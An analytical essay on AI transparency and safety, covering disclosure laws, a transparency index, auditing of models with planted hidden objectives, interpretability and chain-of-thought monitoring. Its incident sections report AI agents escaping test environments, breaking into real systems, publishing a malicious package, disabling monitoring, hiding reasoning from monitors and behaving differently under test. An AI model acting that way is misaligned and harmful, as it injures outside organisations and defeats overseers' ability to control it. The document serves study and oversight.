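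Cryptography can give the public some assurance without revealing a secret rule. Kroll and colleagues describe how in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). In simplified form:

1. Before making any decisions, an agency takes its decision rule $p$ and a random number $r$, and publishes a commitment $c = C(p, r)$. This works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the rule from $c$, and the agency cannot later claim to have committed to a different rule.
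2. The agency applies the rule to each person's data $x$ and announces the result $y$.
3. It also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The statement is that the agency knows some $p$ and $r$ for which $c = C(p, r)$ and $y = p(x)$.
4. If a dispute arises, a court can order the agency to reveal $p$ and $r$, and can check them against $c$.

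Anyone can verify the proof and so confirm that the agency used the same rule for everyone and did not change it afterwards. Kroll and colleagues discuss the American visa lottery, where applicants cannot tell whether the draw was fair. With a commitment and a suitable source of random numbers, the government could prove that it had run the draw as promised.

These proofs show that an agency applied its rule consistently, but the rule itself may be bad. In Houston they could have shown that SAS had used the same program for every teacher, but not that the program measured good teaching or that the district had supplied the right test results. An agency can also prove that its rule has a particular property, such as not using race as an input, if someone first states the property precisely. People still have to decide which properties matter, and to do that they need to discuss the rule's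 purpose in public.

### What AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies publish about their foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. Companies receive one point for each item they disclose, out of a possible 100. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. IBM received 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

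The researchers made the test harder in 2025, so that year's fall does not prove that companies became much more secretive. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have. The rise in 2024 happened because the researchers had begun asking companies to submit reports, and the companies used these to reveal things they had not published before.

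There is better evidence that particular companies became less transparent. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the top scorers. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. Mistral's score fell 37 points in the year it stopped submitting a report, which may explain part of the drop. Meta's score fell 29 points even though it submitted one.

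Companies disclosed least about how they make their models. On average they earned 9.2 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources, but 17.8 of the 36 for how people use the models and what happens after release. Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee a good score. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek at 32 points and Alibaba at 26, though anyone can download their models.

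Some of what companies publish is close to what Fox calls opaque transparency. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A regulator who reads that a model scored 90% on a test therefore cannot tell whether the model can solve the problems or had already seen the answers.

The index is a limited form of soft accountability. The researchers question companies about their disclosures, and these exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average in 2025. But companies can refuse to take part, as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia did, and the only consequence is a poor ranking. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

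### Duties to publish

Several governments now require AI developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It mainly covers companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026.

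| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public receives | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Safety framework | Summary of the training data |
| What authorities receive | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Technical documentation on request; for the most capable models, reports of serious incidents |
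| Maximum fine | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

Under all three regimes, some of the information goes only to authorities. This makes sense if the aim is accountability to a regulator, and it protects details that attackers could exploit. The EU relies on this the most. Its regulators can demand documents, test a model themselves and order a provider to withdraw it, while the public is entitled to little more than the summary of training data.

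The fines differ greatly in size. A company with revenues of 10 billion euros could owe the EU 300 million euros. A million-dollar fine in California would be at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to fall under the state's main duties. A single fine would therefore do such a company little harm, though repeated violations and bad publicity might do more.

California's law also lets companies set much of the standard the state judges them by. The state can fine a company for failing to publish its framework, making false statements about its risks or breaking its own framework. The law does not forbid a company from releasing a dangerous model if the company has made the required disclosures and followed its own framework. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying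 by the technology industry.

Published rules let critics check a company's conduct, even when the company wrote the rules itself. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly violating California's SB 53 as a result, when it released a new coding model. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Without a published framework, the group would have had no commitments to compare with the release. But a company that expects such accusations has a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

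*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The government's half of the bargain looks less developed, and the report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Employees could fill some of the gaps, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of workers the law protects.

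Another California law requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI announced the incident that month and published a longer report in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November.

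The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, as Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The undisclosed incidents may have been minor or similar to ones OpenAI had already described, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. Still, if the figures are right, investigators with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

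Bonta also used OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against the company. The complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out for a difficulty every major AI lab has identified.

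The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, legal claims much older than SB 53. It may rely on these older claims because SB 53 defines a reportable loss of control as one that causes death or bodily injury, whereas the break-in exposed data. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of 2,500 dollars for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, they would owe a total of 265,000 dollars. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person OpenAI's statements misled.

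The other remedies could matter more. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged violations. Such an order could control how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 mostly penalises companies for failing to disclose information or breaking their own rules.

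## Safety: whether a system must be understood to be safe

Accountability mostly begins after something has gone wrong, whereas the aim of safety is to prevent the harm. Outsiders can read about one organisation's failures and avoid repeating them, developers can look for hidden faults in a model before they release it, and overseers can read a model's reasoning while it works. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides oversight in nearly the same way, into auditing, monitoring and investigating incidents. All of these need information, but not always an understanding of how the model works. Some philosophers think a medical system nobody understands can still be safe enough to use if people have tested it well.

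### Learning from other people's failures

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, encouraged other AI labs to review their own records.

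In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers download most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.

Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, which added a fourth incident. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had agreed to investigate independently, and Anthropic's staff noticed the omission while assembling transcripts for it, before it had reached any conclusions. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

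Disclosure by one company also lets others test for the same fault. Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of its own incidents, and one that draws on OpenAI's incident. It also released the full Mythos 5 transcript for other researchers to analyse. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the remedies UK AISI adopted after its own tests led AI agents to act against real people: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them.

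This is good evidence that other organisations can use what is published, but weaker evidence that publication makes anyone safer, because there is no record of the incidents it prevented.

Publishing quickly can also spread a mistake. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied only on what they said they believed. A lab that read only the first report might have checked its network settings but not its models. Outsiders who have the transcript can now check Anthropic's second interpretation.

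Much of the useful information never became public. METR can see confidential material and speak to employees, and Anthropic notified the affected organisations directly. Publication helps people learn from failures, but those best placed to prevent a repeat often need more detail than the public gets.

### Searching a model for a planted fault

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well auditors can find a fault in a language model before it causes an incident. They planted a fault in a model and asked several teams to find it.

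Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a second model, called a reward model. Reward models can be biased in odd ways. Marks and colleagues created the fault by training a language model to exploit a set of these biases, even when the results were no good to the user. For example, it learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, so it might add chocolate to a dish where it did not belong. They then trained it not to reveal this objective.

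Four teams examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data.

The experiment directly supports the claim that access matters, at least for auditors. But the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison cannot show how much each one helps. Searching training data is also different from interpretability, because a team that finds training documents about reward models and chocolate can guess the objective without following any of the model's computation.

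In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as deferring too readily to users or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained the model not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent, questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. They repeated each audit 16 times. The table shows, for some of the tools, how often one of the guesses was right. In the second, third and fourth rows, another AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditor.

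| What the auditor could use | Needs the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, and plain text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, and prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, and answers whose opening words the auditor chooses | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

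The most successful tools did not look inside the model, and the honesty tool made the auditor perform worse. Other internal tools helped with some models. Five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from example conversations instead.

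Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the auditing agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not tell the evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A better auditor might get more from the same tools, so the results do not show that a model's internals contain little of value.

An auditor may also need more access than ordinary users have. A company can offer a chatbot without letting people choose the opening words of its answers or remove the chat format. An auditor who wants to use these methods needs the company's cooperation, even though neither involves reading the weights.

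The value of internal access also depends on the fault being sought. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models for clinical use. Three internal tools helped an auditing agent find racial biases, but one of them made it worse at finding age biases. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that access to the model matters more for detecting lies and manipulation, while data and computing power matter more for traditional fairness audits. It also reports that some access was important, but more could bring diminishing returns.

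An auditor with full access can still miss a fault that nobody planted. Anthropic had every weight of Claude Mythos 5, but its audit before release did not reveal how misaligned the model was because the auditors lacked a suitable test. They had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and left the model no permitted way to succeed. Anthropic has since added such a test.

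### Whether interpretability can detect deception

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a prominent case for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model may behave well in order to mislead people. He compares testing a model for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Researchers who could see the model's internal workings might catch it planning to deceive, whatever it said.

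Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, which would have a high chance of finding many kinds of problem, including deception, power-seeking and ways for users to get round a model's safeguards. Developers could scan a model, change its training and scan it again to see whether the problem had gone. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei worried that very powerful AI might arrive first. He wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean they had found about 3% at most.

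Critics, some of them interpretability researchers, accept that behavioural tests are unreliable but think that methods for looking inside a model have equally serious problems. The tools miss things and leave errors, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is doing to check them against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its internal activity so that the tools miss deception. Above all, the critics doubt that anyone could prove that a model is *not* deceptive. Finding a deceptive mechanism is important evidence, but researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place.

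How reassuring a clean scan should be depends on how often the scan catches real faults. Let $p$ be the chance that a model has a hidden fault before the scan, and $d$ the chance that the scan finds the fault if there is one. If the scan never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean scan still has the fault is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a fault. If a scan catches 60% of faults, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 4.3%. If it catches 99%, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate for faults they planted themselves, but they do not know whether it is the same for faults that arise naturally in training.

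The critics still want interpretability as one safeguard among several. A weak test can be valuable if it fails in different cases from the others. If a behavioural test misses 10% of dangerous models, an internal test misses 20%, and the misses are independent, only 2% of dangerous models pass both tests. If the internal test misses every dangerous model that the behavioural test misses, adding it catches no more of them.

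The two sides disagree less than they appear to. A method that finds most problems could meet Anthropic's goal and still be far too unreliable to rule out deception in a system much more intelligent than people, which is the critics' main concern. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concludes that researchers should judge their methods by how well they perform on concrete safety tasks. He cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model suspected it was being tested, where simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

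Anthropic's investigation of the Mythos 5 incident suggests that the scan Amodei hoped for is not yet available. Its internal tools gave only weak evidence that the model's statements might not match its internal state. The investigators trusted the model's written reasoning and answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. They also used interpretability as the critics recommend, to check one imperfect source of evidence against others.

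### Reading a model's reasoning as it works

An audit usually happens before release, but a model may go wrong after release, during a task that takes hours. Developers therefore use monitors, often other AI models, that watch an AI agent and can block an action or alert a person. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's "monitorability" as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

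A monitor can learn a lot from an agent's chain of thought. Suppose an agent deletes a log file. The action looks the same whether it is routine maintenance or an attempt to hide a mistake. If the agent has written "this log shows that I changed the wrong account", a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell which it is. Models may also need to write out their steps for very hard tasks, which would make it difficult to carry out a complicated plan without leaving evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

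This kind of transparency does not require anyone to understand the network. The company also does not have to publish the reasoning, since it may be read only by a monitoring program. But the reasoning can mislead the monitor, and the experiments with planted hints showed that models often leave out what influenced them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that such monitoring will miss some misbehaviour. They recommend investing in it alongside other safeguards, and warn that developers could lose it by how they build and train later models.

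Early evidence was fairly encouraging. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning when asked to, which suggested that they might also be bad at hiding things from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but models had less control after more post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves.

Later results were worse for monitoring. Another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models can do more reasoning without writing it down as their basic ability to predict text improves, and after some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text produced by other models can both give a model more control over what it writes. Wang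 and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion a few weeks later in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its pre-release tests of models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that some properties that monitors depend on are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models can solve harder problems without written steps and are better at leaving material out of their reasoning when instructed to. They still struggle to do this over very long stretches of reasoning, and the institute did not measure how often models do it in ordinary use.

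Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training method that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. The method does not train the model against a particular monitor, which matters because a model trained that way might learn to write whatever the monitor accepts. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful to monitors, so it is less certain that the method would work as well on the largest commercial models.

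Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, wants companies to publish regular, externally verified reports on how far their models' designs allow reasoning that nobody can read. A company might gain an advantage from a design that is more capable but harder to monitor, and outsiders can object to that choice only if they know about it.

Readable reasoning can also make a monitor worse. Anthropic tested new monitors on its incident records and found that those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. The same monitors caught the other incidents Anthropic tested, and a separate set, which can block actions immediately, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Developers therefore have good reason to read a model's reasoning, but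 also to keep a monitor that does not rely on it.

### Reliability without understanding

If people can't fully interpret a model or rely on its written reasoning, they might judge it by its results. The philosopher Alex John London defended this approach for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. Patients accept these drugs because careful studies and long experience show that they work. London argues that doctors should judge medical AI the same way, and that demanding an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate tool.

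London also notes that doctors' theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, for example, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, and this plausible mechanism made the treatment look safe. The danger became clear only when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo in a trial and found that more patients died on the drugs.

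In 2021 Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argued more generally that people can be justified in trusting an opaque medical algorithm if it is a reliable process, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Developers can gather evidence of reliability by checking whether the program does what they designed it to do and whether its results match reality, testing whether it copes with changes to its inputs or assumptions, and examining its record in earlier use. Experts can also judge whether its results make sense. Durán and Jongsma think that what a doctor should do also depends on what the patient wants, so a reliable result does not settle the decision.

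The claim that a system must be interpretable to be safe faces a strong objection. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to flag X-rays that may show a broken wrist. The network has performed well at several similar hospitals, a radiologist still looks at every image, and staff regularly compare its error rate with the original results. It would be hard to call this system unsafe merely because nobody can say what each weight does.

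Transparency is still necessary under this argument. The hospital has to know which patients the developers tested the network on, how they chose them, what errors the network made and whether anyone has changed it since. Patients could still be safe if nobody disclosed any of this, but the hospital would have no good reason to think so. London, like Durán and Jongsma, in effect asks for transparency about the tests instead of the model's workings.

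### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Rare failures are a problem for drugs and AI alike. Suppose that a failure occurs independently in each case with probability $p$, and that developers see none in $n$ tests. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

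If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. An AI developer can usually run many more tests than that, because testing a model on a computer costs less than putting a patient through a trial. But a popular model may handle many millions of tasks a day. To be confident that it fails less than once in ten million tasks, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

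The calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, and Anthropic's incidents show that this assumption can be misleading. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts the company searched. Yet when Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The failure was rare mainly because the situation was rare, so millions more tests of ordinary tasks would have revealed almost nothing about it.

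Drugs can also cause trouble when conditions change, for instance when a patient takes two at once. But a pill contains the same molecule every time, and doctors have long studied how human bodies differ. A hospital that uses an AI system may replace its scanner, treat a different population or install a new version of the software. The pneumonia model that Adams discusses could have become wrong about patients with asthma as soon as a hospital used it to decide whom to admit.

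Small changes can affect how an AI agent behaves. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. A developer who tested only the first placement would have greatly overestimated the reminder as a safeguard.

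Defenders of the reliability argument can reply that hospitals should use a system only in conditions where it has been tested, and keep measuring its performance. This is a good answer for the wrist scanner, but the approach is much less practical for a general agent with internet access, because people use such agents for tasks that nobody has listed in advance. Knowing how the agent works would help developers predict what it will do in a new situation, which they cannot do from its average score.

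The comparison with drug trials is weakest when a model can recognise that it is being tested. A drug does not change its behaviour because it is in a trial, although patients may change theirs. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's newer models can often recognise a test. Such a model might give the answers its evaluators want and then behave differently with real users. In that case, even a million successful tests would show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

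A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in ordinary use. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result does not establish what they would do on the real internet.

A model's stated suspicion may not explain its behaviour. At one point in the replayed transcript, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step in about 45% of runs either way. The model abandoned its original route entirely only when a message stated outright that the target was a live system, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

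Developers can make tests more realistic and check what models do in actual use. They can also adjust a model's internal activity to make it less likely to identify a situation as a test, then see whether its behaviour changes, as in work that Nanda cites. This adjustment requires some knowledge of the model's internals, though far less than a complete account. Good testing can largely replace understanding for a narrow medical tool. But when a general agent may recognise a test, people need some understanding of the agent to know how far to trust the results.

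### Readable but still unsafe

A system can also be completely transparent and dangerous. Imagine a hospital that calculates doses of gentamicin, an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the body, with the published rule

$$\text{daily dose in milligrams} = 5 \times \text{weight in kilograms}.$$

Suppose a hospital sets drug doses by a simple rule that ignores how well the patient's kidneys work. Anyone can understand the rule, and the hospital can explain every dose, but the rule could poison someone with kidney disease. Because the rule is so clear, a pharmacist could spot the omission and correct it quickly. Until someone does, patients are no safer than if the same rule were hidden.

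Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another of Anthropic's incidents, was far from transparent in its internal workings, but its written reasoning was easy to follow. Its task was to attack a fictional company, and it came across a real one with a similar name. Unlike Mythos 5, it recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. It almost never questioned this assumption, and it went on to download user data in bulk and delete records.

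When Anthropic replayed the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. New monitors that read its reasoning also detected the danger, but the original exercise had run without them.

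## When more information does harm

A pharmacist could quickly correct the gentamicin rule because anyone can see that it ignores the kidneys, but people do not always look for mistakes in a rule they can read. In one large set of experiments, people who could see a model's formula were worse at correcting one of its errors than people who saw only its predictions. Disclosure can also help people game a system, expose the people whose data trained it, or help attackers. Some of these harms come from the choice of what to reveal and to whom, rather than from transparency itself.

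### Seeing the formula and missing the error

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. Everyone who had a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, while others had only a black box. In both groups, the model used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight. The first two experiments also included a group with no model.

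After practising on ten apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were included to test whether participants would spot a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overvalued a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

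People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they stayed no closer to those predictions than people with the eight-input black box, even though following the model exactly would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. The published test statistics imply a small effect, of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which repeated the first with prices closer to the American average.

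Two later experiments suggest a reason. In one, participants estimated every price themselves before they met the model, and the researchers measured how far each person then moved towards its prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}.$$

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave about the same weight to the two-input formula as to the eight-input black box. But people who saw a formula corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd apartments. In the last experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note about an apartment's unusual layout. People studying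 a formula probably pay less attention to the apartment.

These participants were members of the public with little at stake, and a professional valuer would be more likely to question three bathrooms. But expertise does not fully prevent misplaced trust. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists trusted the charts from popular interpretability tools too much.

It seems accurate to say that the formula made the model more transparent but made people worse at one task, and that a short note about the apartment largely solved the problem. A defender of transparency could reply that the formula was the wrong information to disclose. They could cite Hayes and colleagues, who tie transparency to a purpose, and argue that a formula that helps people predict a model may not help them catch its errors. This is fair, but if harmful disclosures never count as transparency, no experiment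 could show that transparency does harm.

### Explanations that persuade

More recent experiments often test explanations instead of formulas. *AI Knows Best* (2025), a study of people who made tutoring decisions with an AI's help, distinguishes over-reliance, which is following an incorrect suggestion, from under-reliance, which is ignoring a correct one and getting the answer wrong. An explanation that merely makes an AI more convincing will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

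Explanations can raise people's average accuracy while leading them to accept more of an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, people follow 75% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they get $60 + 12 = 72$ questions right. With explanations, they follow 85% and 60%, and get $68 + 8 = 76$ right. They are more accurate overall, but they now accept 12 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 8. That is an improvement if the questions are about film trivia, but it may not be if a mistake means missing a tumour.

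Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2025 study in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent. Sources let people check an answer, which a fluent explanation may discourage them from doing.

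Explanations also seem to matter less than their advocates hope. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this gap.

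In 2023, however, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. So the harm comes mainly from the content of explanations, and designers can test for it by including cases where the AI is wrong.

### Ten limits of seeing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the more general assumption that people who can see a system will know how it works and be able to govern it. *Seeing without knowing* presents ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. The table gives an invented example of each.

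| Limitation | Example |
|---|---|
| Transparency may come without power | Critics show that a score is biased, but nobody has to change it |
| It can harm people | A welfare office publishes case files that identify claimants |
| It can hide things deliberately | A company buries a bad test result in an enormous release |
| It suggests a false choice between secrecy and full openness | A city debates publishing its whole model and never considers showing it to an auditor |
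| It leaves the work to individuals | Every borrower has to read and compare lenders' notices |
| It may not build trust | Patients trust a diagnostic tool less once they know its error rate |
| Professionals control what others see | Engineers decide which details are too technical to share |
| It favours seeing over understanding | A developer releases weights that nobody can read |
| It has technical limits | The developers cannot follow the model either |
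| It has limits in time | A description of the March model is wrong by June |

Most of these limitations are reasons to expect less from transparency, not evidence that it does harm. The exceptions are harm to vulnerable people and deliberate concealment, which may leave people worse off than if the organisation had released less.

An organisation can conceal information by releasing more documents than its critics have time to read. At one minute a page, a person would need more than eight working years to read a million pages. The organisation can say that it has hidden nothing, so a critic who missed the important page seems to be at fault. Language models weaken this tactic because they can now search such a release quickly. But a search is less useful to someone who does not know what to look for, and it cannot find what the organisation left out.

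Flooding people with information overwhelms the critical audience that *Transparent to whom* describes as necessary for holding algorithms accountable. The fault is in the content, and an accurate index or summary would correct much of it. In AI, too little information may be the more common problem. Smith and colleagues also cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found their information was often lacking and uneven.

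### Gaming a published rule

Publishing a rule can make it less accurate. Suppose a lender notices that people who have lived at one address for three years are more likely to repay, and lends only to them. The lender then publishes the rule, and half of the applicants who would have failed the test falsely claim to have lived at a relative's address for years.

| | Accepted, would repay | Accepted, would not repay | Share of loans repaid |
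|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rule | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Published rule | 45 | 30 | 60% |

Nobody has become more or less likely to repay. The lender used the address as a proxy, a sign of something it could not observe directly, and the address stopped being a good sign once people could easily fake it. The lender might respond by requiring five years at an address, which would hurt honest applicants who had moved.

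If the lender instead published a rule about missed payments, people who wanted a better score would have to pay their bills on time, which is what the lender cares about. Publication therefore does most damage when people can change an input without changing what it stands for. In the address example, the underlying fault is the lender's choice of proxy, and publishing the rule both exposes that fault and makes it worse.

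Some organisations have no better input available. Whatever signals a bank uses to detect fraud, fraudsters could avoid them and still commit fraud. The bank therefore keeps its fraud filter secret, though it can still show the filter to an auditor.

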